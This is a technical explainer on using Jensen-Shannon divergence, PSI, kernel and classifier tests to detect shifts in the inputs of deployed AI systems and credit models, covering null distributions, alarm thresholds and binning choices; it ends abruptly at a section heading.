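# Jensen-Shannon divergence and change-point tests for detecting shifts in a deployed AI system's inputs, and their limits

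## Computing Jensen-Shannon divergence and setting an alarm threshold

A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of data at one time or place and that at another. Banks watch for shifts in the data their credit models receive, because a model that worked well on past applicants may do worse on different ones. Operators of AI systems such as chatbots can apply the same statistics to their systems' inputs. In both cases a monitor compares a reference, such as the model's development data or its evaluation set, with a window, the latest batch of inputs.

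A divergence monitor makes this comparison between two lists of proportions. An analyst sorts the reference and the window into the same B bins, such as income bands or types of question, and divides each bin's count by the total for that dataset. This gives shares p₁ to p_B for the reference and q₁ to q_B for the window. The analyst must then reduce the difference between the lists to one number and decide how large that number may grow before someone investigates.

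### The formulas, with one example worked by hand

Credit-risk teams mostly use three formulas. All three use the logarithm of a ratio of shares, and their results are in nats when the logarithm is natural.

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)
- Population stability index (PSI): Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which equals KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)
- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD): ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R), where R is the equal mixture, rᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

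KL divergence changes when P and Q swap places. PSI removes this asymmetry by adding the divergences in both directions. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* that this makes PSI identical to the Jeffreys divergence. JSD removes the asymmetry by measuring each list's divergence from the average of the two.

Suppose half of the reference inputs concern billing and half concern anything else, and in this week's window the split is 70/30.

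- The mixture is (0.6, 0.4).
- KL(P‖R) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204
- KL(Q‖R) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216
- JSD is the average of the two, 0.0210 nats.

For the same pair KL is 0.087 in one direction and 0.082 in the other, so PSI is 0.169.

JSD never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693, because rᵢ is at least half of pᵢ and so the ratio pᵢ/rᵢ is at most 2. It reaches this limit only when the two lists have no occupied bin in common. PSI has no upper limit, and a single empty bin can make it infinite. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports an example with simulated loan applicants. The bin for very large outstanding balances was empty in the development data and held a few applicants in the later data. PSI was infinite, although the distribution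 of balances had not changed and the two samples overlapped by 99%. According to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026), practitioners handle this by setting the infinite term to zero or merging bins. JSD needs no such fix, because a bin that is empty in the reference and holds 1% of the window adds only ½ × 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.0035 nats.

The square root of JSD is a metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This is useful for tracking drift across several windows. JSD itself does not have this property, though some authors say it does. For the distributions (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the JSD is 0.216 between each consecutive pair but 0.693 between the first and last, which is more than the other two combined.

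Published thresholds depend on whether the software computes the divergence or the distance (its square root), and whether it uses nats or bits. The 50/50 against 70/30 pair has a divergence of 0.021 in nats or 0.030 in bits, and a distance of 0.145 using nats or 0.174 using bits. An alarm limit of "Jensen-Shannon above 0.1" therefore triggers on this pair if the software computes the distance, but not if it computes the divergence. Some papers mix these conventions up. *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Mateos, Riveaud and Lamberti, 2017) calls JSD a distance measure and states that its values are in bits, yet its largest entries are 0.693, the maximum in nats, which would be 1 in bits. Before borrowing a threshold, it helps to compute JSD for two lists with nothing in common and check whether the result is 0.693, 0.833 or 1.

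### What JSD looks like when nothing has changed

Two samples from the same source almost never have identical shares, so JSD is almost always above zero even without a shift. Setting a threshold above that noise requires knowing the distribution of JSD under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the reference and the window come from the same distribution. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derived it by extending a result of Bilal Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo for PSI. They say the distribution of JSD had not been studied before, which is slightly overstated because Mateos and colleagues credit Grosse and co-workers with an earlier significance formula for alphabets of up to five symbols.

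The derivation is short. Let the reference hold n inputs and the window m.

1. Write dᵢ for the gap pᵢ − qᵢ between the observed shares, and xᵢ for dᵢ/(2rᵢ). Then pᵢ = rᵢ(1 + xᵢ) and qᵢ = rᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and JSD = ½ Σ rᵢ [(1 + xᵢ) ln(1 + xᵢ) + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − xᵢ)].
2. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Put that into the bracket and the first-order terms cancel, which leaves xᵢ². So JSD ≈ ½ Σ rᵢxᵢ² = ⅛ Σ dᵢ²/rᵢ.
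3. That sum is a Pearson statistic, the familiar "squared difference over expected value". Under the null hypothesis both samples share one true proportion πᵢ per bin, and rᵢ settles near it. The gap dᵢ has mean zero and variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)(1/n + 1/m).
4. In large samples the gaps are jointly normal. They must add up to zero, so only B − 1 of them are free, and the Pearson statistic follows (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom.
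5. Hence JSD follows ⅛ (1/n + 1/m) χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom.

With ten bins, the chi-square statistic has nine degrees of freedom and exceeds 16.92 only 5% of the time when there is no shift. For n = m = 1,000, the 5% threshold is therefore ⅛ × 0.002 × 16.92 = 0.0042 nats. Without a shift, JSD averages 0.00225 nats, about half the threshold. The 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a single comparison of independent inputs.

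The same expansion applied to PSI gives Σ dᵢ²/rᵢ, without the factor of one eighth. For small shifts, PSI ≈ 8 JSD, so dividing a PSI threshold by eight gives the equivalent JSD threshold. The conversion is still good for the twenty-percentage-point shift in the worked example, where 0.169/8 is 0.0212 and the true JSD is 0.0210. For larger shifts, PSI grows faster than 8 JSD.

When the reference and window each contain n inputs, JSD is also exactly G/(4n), where G is the classical likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether two samples come from populations with the same proportions. Results about G therefore also apply to JSD. Ba simulated 10,000 pairs of samples without a shift and found that G exceeded its 5% threshold in 4.9% of them with ten bins and 1,000 inputs per sample, and in 5.8% with five bins and 100 inputs per sample.

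The scaling is easy to get wrong. If the reference is enormous, 1/n drops out and the statistic to compare with chi-square is 8m × JSD, which is the only form Ba lists for JSD. Applying this shortcut to two samples of equal size ignores half of the noise. For PSI with five bins, Ba found that this mistake raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32% of comparisons. The same arithmetic gives about 49% with ten bins.

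Another mistake is to divide the divergence by its standard error and test the resulting z-value against a normal distribution, as Sudjianto and Burakov propose for PSI. Normal approximations rely on a statistic's first-order response to small changes in the data. With no shift, PSI and JSD are at their minimum, so that response is zero. Ba shows that the divergence and its standard error both go to zero as the shift does, so their ratio is not normally distributed under the null hypothesis. Once a shift exists, the z-value can be used to put an interval around the shift's size.

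### How well the threshold performs

Karasan and Hekimoğlu tested the threshold on artificial data. They drew pairs of samples from the same normal distribution to count false alarms, then moved the mean of one sample by a quarter of a standard deviation and counted detections. The table gives their results for JSD at equal sample sizes. For comparison, the last column gives the test's power, meaning its probability of detecting that shift, calculated from the noncentral chi-square approximation with ten equally filled bins.

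| Inputs in each sample | False alarms | Shifts detected | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3% | 27% | about 33% |
| 400 | 3.4% | 55% | about 66% |
| 600 | 3.6% | 85% | about 86% |
| 800 | 3.6% | 84% | about 95% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 97% | about 99% |

It is believable that 200 inputs are too few to reliably detect a modest shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, and that 1,000 are enough. The reference and the window have to grow together. With 200 inputs in the reference, raising the window from 200 to 1,000 increased the detection rate only from 27% to 48%, because the noise in the reference did not shrink.

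The detailed results are more doubtful. At every reference size, a window of 800 detected shifts less well than a window of 600, for PSI and KL as well as JSD. More data should not weaken a test whose bins stay fixed, so the set-up for 800 probably differed from the rest.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu also conclude that JSD is the conservative choice, with fewer false alarms than PSI or KL but lower power in small samples. With 200 inputs in each sample, PSI raised false alarms in 5.6% of trials and detected 32% of the shifts. KL's false-alarm rate reached 7.1% with 200 inputs in one sample and 1,000 in the other. But at equal sample sizes JSD is a rescaled G statistic, and Ba did not find G similarly conservative at 1,000 inputs. JSD's low false-alarm rates may come from how the normal samples were binned, which left few inputs in the tail bins. The rates are therefore weak grounds for preferring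 JSD, and a better reason is that it handles empty bins well.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu compare default probabilities from three theoretical models of company failure, using ten bins and a stated 1,000 borrowers. They give a critical JSD of 0.0123, but their own formula gives 0.0042. The larger figure would suit samples of about 340. The discrepancy does not affect their conclusion, since the smallest JSD between any two models was 0.031, but a reader who used 0.0123 to compare samples of 1,000 inputs each would set the alarm threshold almost three times too high. They acknowledge that all of the data are simulated and call for a check on real default records.

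### Significance against fixed bands

Most banks use a rule of thumb for PSI instead of a calculated threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace the rule to a 1994 textbook by E. M. Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. The rule has spread beyond credit, and Alibaba Cloud's *population stability index*, a help page for its machine-learning platform, repeats it.

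The bands vary by source. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2, as does *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a guide from the statistics vendor Minitab. Sudjianto and Burakov use 0.02 and 0.10. A PSI of 0.15 is thus a minor change under *Metric Hub*'s bands but a reason to recalibrate the model in Sudjianto and Burakov's credit framework.

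What bothers the critics more is that a fixed band ignores sample size. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that the benchmarks make no reference to the rate of false alarms or of missed shifts, and Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, call the cut-offs arbitrary and offer a chi-square measure in their place. The null distribution shows how much this matters. For ten bins:

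| Inputs in each sample | 5% threshold, JSD | 5% threshold, PSI | False alarms if the limit is PSI = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.338 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.169 | 35% |
| 400 | 0.011 | 0.085 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0042 | 0.034 | about 1 in 10 million |

A fixed threshold triggers too easily in a small window and almost never in a large one. Under the null hypothesis of no shift, PSI tends to decrease as the sample grows, so larger samples call for smaller thresholds. Minitab tells users the opposite, that PSI tends to increase with sample size and larger samples might need larger thresholds.

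The two approaches give opposite results for the quarter-of-a-standard-deviation shift. Its PSI is about 0.06, which Lewis's rule classes as "no substantial change", yet with 1,000 inputs in each sample the chi-square test detects it almost every time. Ba works through a similar case for a banking chatbot that handles 5,000 messages a week. Between two weeks, the share of balance inquiries rises from 25% to 33%, while transfers, billing and other questions shrink. The PSI is 0.036, well within Lewis's "no substantial change" range, but the JSD is about 0.0045, roughly nine times the 5% threshold of 0.0005 for five bins and samples of that size.

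Significance tests also have a drawback, because with enough data they detect shifts too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 customers, one with 50% men and one with 50.5%, and get a p-value of 0.15%. (They treat the first sample as exact. Allowing for sampling noise in both gives about 2.5%, still under the usual 5%.) Few practitioners would call that population unstable. A large bank rescores millions of accounts a month, and at that scale a significance test would raise an alarm for almost any real population.

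Sudjianto and Burakov defend PSI's familiar bands by arguing that they reflect decades of experience with which values preceded trouble in credit portfolios. That argument is fair where such experience exists, but it doesn't support using the same numbers in a chatbot monitor, where nobody has a comparable record. They also prefer PSI to JSD for monitoring because it reacts more strongly to extreme changes. This is a weak reason when shifts are small, because all of these divergences then become multiples of the same Pearson sum, and a correctly scaled threshold cancels the multiple.

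The usual way around the large-sample problem is to use an effect size, which measures how big a shift is and does not grow merely because the sample does. Du Pisanie and colleagues offer two. Their overlap statistic adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin, so the 50/50 and 70/30 lists overlap by 80%, a figure that can be explained to a board without p-values. Their other measure averages the standardised change in each bin's share. It gives 0.01 for the 100,000 customers, below the 0.1 they suggest as the limit of practical importance. Choosing a cut-off is still a judgement, though. When they moved 5% of applicants between the levels of six attributes, a limit of 0.1 missed the shift in four of the six, and they lowered it to 0.05 for that example.

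Ba's scale, in nats, labels a divergence under 0.01 "negligible", 0.01 to 0.05 "small", and so on up to "large" above 0.20. The scale should distinguish between types of divergence but doesn't. For small shifts, JSD is a quarter of KL, so the chatbot's shift is "small" by its KL of 0.018 but "negligible" by its JSD of 0.0045.

A sensible alarm rule needs both a chi-square threshold to screen out noise and a minimum effect size, fixed in advance, to screen out shifts too small to matter. Statistics alone cannot determine the minimum effect size. *Measuring Data Drift with the Unstable Population Indicator* (Haas and Sibbald, 2024) advises against any common cut-off and recommends choosing one according to the use. Minitab suggests revising thresholds according to how well they track the model's performance.

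Once someone has chosen the smallest shift that matters, they can calculate the sample size needed to detect it. With ten bins and two samples of equal size, an 80% chance of detection requires about 3.9/JSD inputs in each sample. The quarter-standard-deviation shift has a JSD of about 0.0075, so detecting it takes about 520 inputs per sample. Ba advises drawing no conclusion from a lack of alarms if the monitor's power to detect the smallest shift that matters is below 80%.

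### Choosing the bins

Every number so far depends on where the bins are. Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, objects to PSI for this reason and proposes a version without bins, though Ba notes that it lacks a calibrated threshold. The objection matters little for categories fixed in advance, such as a chatbot's list of intents, but for a continuous quantity the analyst has to choose the bins.

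Bins that are too wide hide changes, because JSD stays at its no-shift level when inputs only move around inside one bin, however much data arrives. Narrow bins reduce power, because each extra bin adds noise and raises the chi-square threshold. For the quarter-standard-deviation shift at 600 inputs a side, the noncentral chi-square approximation gives about 93% power with five equally filled bins, 86% with ten and 74% with twenty. Using few bins is better for detecting a broad, smooth shift, while using many is better for detecting a new cluster of inputs in a narrow range. No single number of bins is best when the type of shift is unknown.

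Karasan and Hekimoğlu give working rules:

- Expect at least 5 inputs per bin in each sample, and preferably 10.
- Keep at least 400 inputs in the smaller sample if the threshold comes from chi-square.
- Use 10 to 20 bins, and fill them equally. Equal widths leave some bins nearly empty when the data are skewed.
- Repeat the comparison with several bin counts and report them all.

The last rule is a check on robustness. If an analyst tries several bin counts and reports the one that raises an alarm, the test's false-alarm rate is no longer 5%.

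Monitors of language models already follow this pattern. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) computes PSI over bins cut at the quantiles of the reference data. This spreads the reference data evenly across the bins. However, although the formulas for PSI and JSD are symmetric, swapping the reference and the window moves the cut points and can change the result.

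### When the chi-square threshold does not hold

Sparse bins are common. JSD stays finite when a bin is empty, and Ba recommends it for small categories with the chi-square calibration unchanged. That recommendation goes too far, because the normal approximation in step 4 still requires a handful of expected inputs per bin. A support chatbot with forty intents, half of them rare, will not have that many for each rare intent in a window of 300 messages. Merging the rare intents solves this problem but may hide growth in one of them.

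A permutation test avoids the chi-square approximation. The analyst pools the n + m inputs, shuffles them, splits them into a new "reference" of n and a new "window" of m, and computes JSD again. Repeating this 999 times estimates how JSD is distributed when the reference and window labels are arbitrary. If the real JSD is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 values, counting itself, it is significant at the 5% level. The shuffled values include sampling noise from both the reference and the window, and the test needs no minimum count per bin. If the bins are set by the reference's quantiles, the program has to recompute them after each shuffle so that the real and shuffled values are calculated the same way. The test assumes that the inputs are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so it fails on dependent data, as the chi-square approximation does.

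du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simpler simulation: draw many windows of size m from the reference's shares, compute the statistic for each, and take the 95th percentile. It suits any of the measures above, but it treats the reference as exact. It is safe when the reference is many times larger than the window. With samples of similar size it brings back the excess of false alarms that Ba measured.

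## Turning prompts into distributions that can be compared

An analyst can divide a credit attribute such as income into ten bins along its scale, but prompts have no such scale, and almost every prompt is new. If each distinct prompt had its own bin, the reference and the window would share almost no bins, and JSD would be near its maximum every week, whether or not anything had changed. To use bins, the analyst therefore has to replace each prompt with something simpler that recurs, such as a topic, a cluster or the model's answer. The analyst can also avoid bins by measuring how similar the prompts are to each other or by training a classifier to predict which sample a prompt came from.

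### What a summary can hide

Replacing prompts with summaries loses information, and the data-processing inequality makes this precise. If one rule f turns every prompt into a summary, then

JSD(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ JSD(P, Q)

The same holds for KL divergence and PSI, and for rules that involve randomness. Merging two bins shows why. The merge loses nothing if both bins grew by the same factor, but if one grew and the other shrank, the changes partly cancel and no later calculation can recover them.

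If the summaries differ by more than sampling noise can explain, the prompts have changed. The absence of an alarm is evidence that the summary is stable, but the prompts may still have changed in ways the summary leaves out.

Suppose a bank's chatbot sorts requests into four topics, each with a quarter of the traffic. In the reference, 95% of "account access" requests are about forgotten passwords and 5% are about getting into a dead relative's account, while in the window the split is 50/50. The topic shares are identical, so the JSD is zero. Splitting account access into its two kinds of request gives a JSD of 0.036 nats, about fifteen times the 5% significance threshold for 1,000 inputs in each sample.

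Real prompts also change in ways that a list of topics would not record. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) read pairs of earlier and later prompts from WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models. The later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions.

Checking many features one at a time has the same weakness. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on artificial data streams in which each feature keeps its distribution but the relation between the features and the label changes. Single-feature JSD, PSI and KL missed every change in four of the five families of streams, and succeeded in the fifth only because of a quirk in the data generator. Kernel and projection tests, which examine all the columns together, detected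 the changes in all five.

The inequality applies to the true distributions, but a monitor has only samples. With few prompts, a crude summary is often better for detecting shifts than a detailed one, just as a few wide bins can work better than many narrow ones.

### Topic labels

Labels are the closest equivalent to credit bins. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft runs on a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. Because staff may not read the users' queries, a language model inside the protected environment labels each query on 17 dimensions, such as intent, tone and output format. Software measures four more directly, such as length and language. ProxyDrift then computes the Jensen-Shannon distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between production and evaluation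 data on each dimension.

ProxyDrift converts the distances into an alignment score to make them easier to interpret. It shuffles the evaluation set's shares among the categories many times and measures how much closer the real match is than a shuffled one. This differs from the permutation test for JSD, which shuffles inputs between the two samples. A high score means the match is much better than chance, but it doesn't show whether the remaining gap is larger than sampling noise.

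The score also compares each dimension separately and then averages the results. Levit and colleagues generated two synthetic datasets of about 1,000 label records, one by drawing every dimension independently, which can pair a legal document with a casual tone, and the other by preserving the main dependencies between dimensions. The first dataset scored 0.897 and the second 0.917, both in the "good" band, so a monitor built on this score could easily miss a change in how the labels combine.

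Labelling errors also hide shifts. When Levit and colleagues generated queries from sets of labels and then labelled those queries, rarer emotions such as curiosity tended to be labelled neutral. Suppose the share of curious queries rises from 5% to 15% and the labeller marks half of them neutral. The true JSD is 0.0145 nats, but the JSD computed from the labels is 0.0069. Revising the categories cut the average mismatch in Microsoft's test from 0.282 to 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1.

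The inequality requires the same labelling rule for the reference and the window. If the vendor updates the labelling model between the two, the labels can shift even though the prompts have not. Relabelling the reference with the new version fixes this.

### Clusters of embeddings

Labels cover only what someone thought to list. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm can then find groups that nobody named in advance. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, developed the best-known measure of this kind. They wanted to know how closely machine-written text resembles human text, but the method works for any two collections:

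1. Embed every text from both collections. They used the language model GPT-2 Large.
2. Pool the embeddings and sort them into k clusters with the k-means algorithm. The default is k = 500.
3. Count the share of each collection in each cluster, which gives two lists of proportions, P and Q.
4. For each weight λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and compute KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R).
5. Convert each divergence to exp(−5 × KL), plot the pairs as a curve, and take the area under it.

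The result is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they become more different. At λ = ½, the average of the two divergences is JSD, so a monitor that only uses JSD can stop after step 3 and apply the usual formula.

MAUVE's rankings seem robust to the choice of embedding model and k. Pillutla and colleagues compared text from models of several sizes and decoding methods, and replacing GPT-2's embeddings with RoBERTa's barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.993). Varying k from 100 to 5,000 gave rank correlations of at least 0.99. The MAUVE value itself can still change, so an alarm threshold based on it has to be recalibrated for each embedding model and each k.

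The values also need a baseline. With 500 equally common clusters and 1,000 prompts in each sample, JSD averages about 0.15 nats when nothing has changed, which is seven times the JSD between the 50/50 and 70/30 splits. Seegmiller and Preum measured a baseline by also scoring random pairs of samples. Random pairs of WildChat samples averaged a MAUVE of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for samples from different periods.

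### How many prompts the categories require

Increasing the number of clusters, k, reveals changes that coarser clusters hide but adds noise, just as increasing the number of bins does. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021) prove in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* that with n texts in each sample, the expected sampling error in JSD is at most of order (√(k/n) + k/n) log n. Estimating JSD to within ε therefore takes roughly k/ε² texts.

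Detecting a shift is easier than estimating its size. The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Telling identical distributions over k categories from ones that are at least ε apart by this measure requires, in the worst case, a sample size on the order of the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε².

With 10,000 categories, estimating JSD to within 0.1 nats takes on the order of 1,000,000 texts per sample, while detecting a total variation distance of 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but they show that a service with 1,000 prompts a week should not use 10,000 clusters.

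Detecting a shift with a JSD of 0.0075 nats required about 520 inputs per sample with ten bins. With 500 roughly equal clusters, it requires about 2,800 by the chi-square approximation, unless the finer clusters reveal more of the shift.

Liu and colleagues also show that with an ideal partition, the error from clustering shrinks like 1/k. Setting this equal to √(k/n) gives k = n^(1/3), or about 10 clusters for 1,000 texts and 17 for 5,000. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) repeats the recommendation. MAUVE's default of 500 clusters is far higher, which is defensible for ranking text generators but a poor choice for a small monitor. However, the ideal partition depends on the two unknown distributions, and k-means is not guaranteed to come close to it.

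Assuming that category frequencies follow a certain pattern can greatly reduce the number of texts needed. If a few categories dominate and the frequencies of the rest fall off as one over the square of their rank, the main error term grows with log k instead of √k, where k is the number of categories. For 10,000 categories, that is about 9 instead of 100, so the same error requires over a hundred times fewer texts, ignoring constants. Real topics often have a few large categories and many small ones. The reduction disappears if the shift breaks the pattern, for example by filling thousands of rare categories at once.

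### The model's outputs

A deployed classifier already reduces each input to one probability per class, so an image with thousands of pixels might become ten numbers. Black box shift detection compares these probabilities between the reference and the window. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) explains that this is justified if only the mix of classes changes, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. The classifier's error pattern must also be invertible, meaning that different class mixes always produce different output mixes. Under these conditions, the inputs have shifted exactly when the outputs have.

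Stable outputs are weaker evidence without the assumption. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, warns that output probabilities can stay nearly stable under changes that later cause failures in subgroups.

A language model's output is free text, so it must be sorted into categories before its distributions can be compared. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) run one fixed prompt 50 or 100 times, each time in a new session, and group equivalent answers by hand. The share of answers in each group gives the response distribution. To monitor the model, they propose repeating the runs and computing the JSD, in bits, between the new distribution and either the original baseline or the previous period's distribution.

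Comparing responses to a fixed prompt detects changes in the model or its settings, but not changes in what users ask for. Comparing responses to live prompts would detect some changes in the inputs, but couldn't tell them apart from changes in the model. An operator could run both comparisons and, if only the responses to live prompts shifted, treat that as a sign that the inputs had changed.

How answers are grouped can greatly affect the results. In one test, the model had to classify a medium-risk borrower, and some answers began with "High risk" but later gave the correct rating. These were counted as errors because only the first verdict was used. Using the whole answer would have raised accuracy on that prompt to 100%.

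Fifty runs is also a small sample. In a second test, the model had to name the best music album ever. Its favourite's share was 90% at baseline and 80% when the user was Spanish. Garcia-Lorite and Merino call the favourite "weakened", but the JSD was 0.014 bits, and the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 0.028 bits for two samples of 50 with two possible answers. They set their tolerance to describe differences, not to test significance, and a monitor would need a significance test.

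Outputs can hide changes in the model as well as changes in the inputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in two small open models, a few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift. A single overall score would also have missed the change because it was concentrated in particular dimensions of behaviour.

### Kernel tests

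A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are, for instance 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between the samples:

MMD² = (average within the reference) + (average within the window) − 2 × (average between them)

If the samples come from the same distribution, prompts are as similar across the samples as within them, and the estimated MMD is near zero. With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are identical. The analyst sets the threshold by shuffling the sample labels, as for JSD. MMD doesn't require clusters, but the analyst must choose the kernel's width, commonly the median distance between the pooled points.

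An embedding is still a summary of the prompt. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a monitoring library, recommends embedding text because raw strings don't represent meaning, but notes that the embedding model's training affects which kinds of drift the test detects. It also advises against fitting any preprocessing on the reference data, since overfitting would make the detector too sensitive.

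Computation is the main practical problem. Two samples of 1,000 involve about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 involve 20 billion. One alternative is the nearest-neighbour test in *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026), which counts how often the nearest neighbours of a reference point also come from the reference sample. On a single graphics processor, this test handled larger samples than MMD before running out of memory.

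Another approach approximates the kernel with random features, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of rows. Pullu and colleagues tested this on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, after injecting artificial changes. When the changes were strong, the test detected 80.4% of the altered segments and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the others. It was not reliable when fewer than 0.6% of the labels had changed.

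The exact kernel test did much worse, with false alarms on 98.4% of unaltered segments. It used small subsamples from the start of each segment and a permutation threshold, whereas the approximate version used whole segments and a threshold taken from earlier, unaltered ones. Real segments differ even without an injected change, and a permutation test flags these differences as shifts. The sampling and the threshold probably affected these results more than the choice of statistic.

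### A classifier as the test

The classifier test compares two samples of prompts without bins or a kernel. The analyst labels each prompt "reference" or "window", trains a classifier on half of them, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% except by luck. The same method can separate evaluation prompts from real traffic.

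The accuracy also gives a minimum for JSD. Let a be the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two samples.

1. Flip a fair coin Y. On heads draw a prompt X from P, and on tails draw it from Q. JSD(P, Q) equals the mutual information between X and Y, that is, how much seeing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the coin.
2. The classifier's guess G depends only on X. By the data-processing inequality, G carries no more information about Y than X does.
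3. The coin starts with ln 2 nats of uncertainty. Once G is known, the only remaining question is whether G is right, which has probability a. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a), the binary entropy.
4. Hence JSD ≥ ln 2 − h(a), for any a of at least 50%.

| Balanced accuracy | JSD is at least |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0.003 nats |
| 65% | 0.046 nats |
| 80% | 0.193 nats |
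| 90% | 0.368 nats |

The bound applies to the true accuracy, so a careful analyst uses the lower end of a confidence interval. It gives only a minimum divergence, so low accuracy doesn't show that the distributions are close, because the classifier may just be poor. Levit and colleagues asked a language model to tell 100 human queries from 100 synthetic ones, and it got 54% right, which is not significantly better than chance. When they told it which signs to look for, it got 65% right on the same queries. The distributions had not changed, so the 54% was no evidence that they were close. With only 200 queries, the confidence interval around 65% reaches down to about 58%, for which the minimum JSD is only 0.013 nats.

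A tiny shift can also produce a significant result. With 1,000 held-out prompts, 52.7% accuracy is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, but it implies only that the JSD is at least 0.0015 nats.

The classifier's advantage is that it can show what changed, since the analyst can read the prompts it most confidently assigns to the window. Rabanser and colleagues used this approach on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets should be alike. Their tests detected a shift, and many of the images most indicative of it were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. The shift was real but did not harm the digit classifier.

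### Which method detects the most

Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2019. They altered two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images and removing a class. They counted how often each combination of summary and test detected the change.

| Summary and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
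|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, one test per class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained neural encoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the samples apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own outputs worked best, and the trained classifier needed more data to match them. The percentages depend on the mix of alterations, some of which were very slight.

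Later work confirms the original measurements but not the ranking of methods. Pullu and colleagues reproduced three of the original methods with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three deep-learning detectors on medical images. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), the trained classifier and the output-based test both succeeded there, and MMD was less accurate. But on Trendyol's table, an approximate MMD did best.

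The best summary also depends on the shift. Images altered to fool a classifier have almost the same pixels as before. In the reproduction, tests on individual pixels detected none of these shifts in CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, but in the original study, tests on the class probabilities detected them 83% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues left language data for future work, and none of these rankings comes from tests on prompts. An operator can find out which monitor suits its own traffic by mixing a known share of unfamiliar prompts into old logs and counting how many of the mixtures each monitor detects.

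## Using the evaluation set as the reference

A bank compares this month's applicants with the past applicants whose records it used to build its model. Both groups applied to the same bank, so it makes sense to ask whether they come from the same distribution. Evaluators, by contrast, write or select the items in an AI evaluation set to probe particular abilities and dangers, not to represent ordinary use. They often include a much higher proportion of dangerous requests than users send, because a representative sample would contain too few to measure how the model responds to them.

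The null hypothesis is therefore false on the first day. Suppose one evaluation item in five is a dangerous request, and one message in a thousand is in real traffic. With two bins, dangerous and other, JSD is 0.072 nats, which is 75 times the 5% threshold for 1,000 inputs in each sample. The alarm would go off at launch and every week afterwards, and the operator would learn from it only that the evaluators had deliberately over-sampled dangerous requests.

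Earlier traffic is a better reference for detecting change. The evaluation set is useful for checking coverage, meaning how well it represents the kinds of input the deployed system receives.

### Why divergence does not measure coverage

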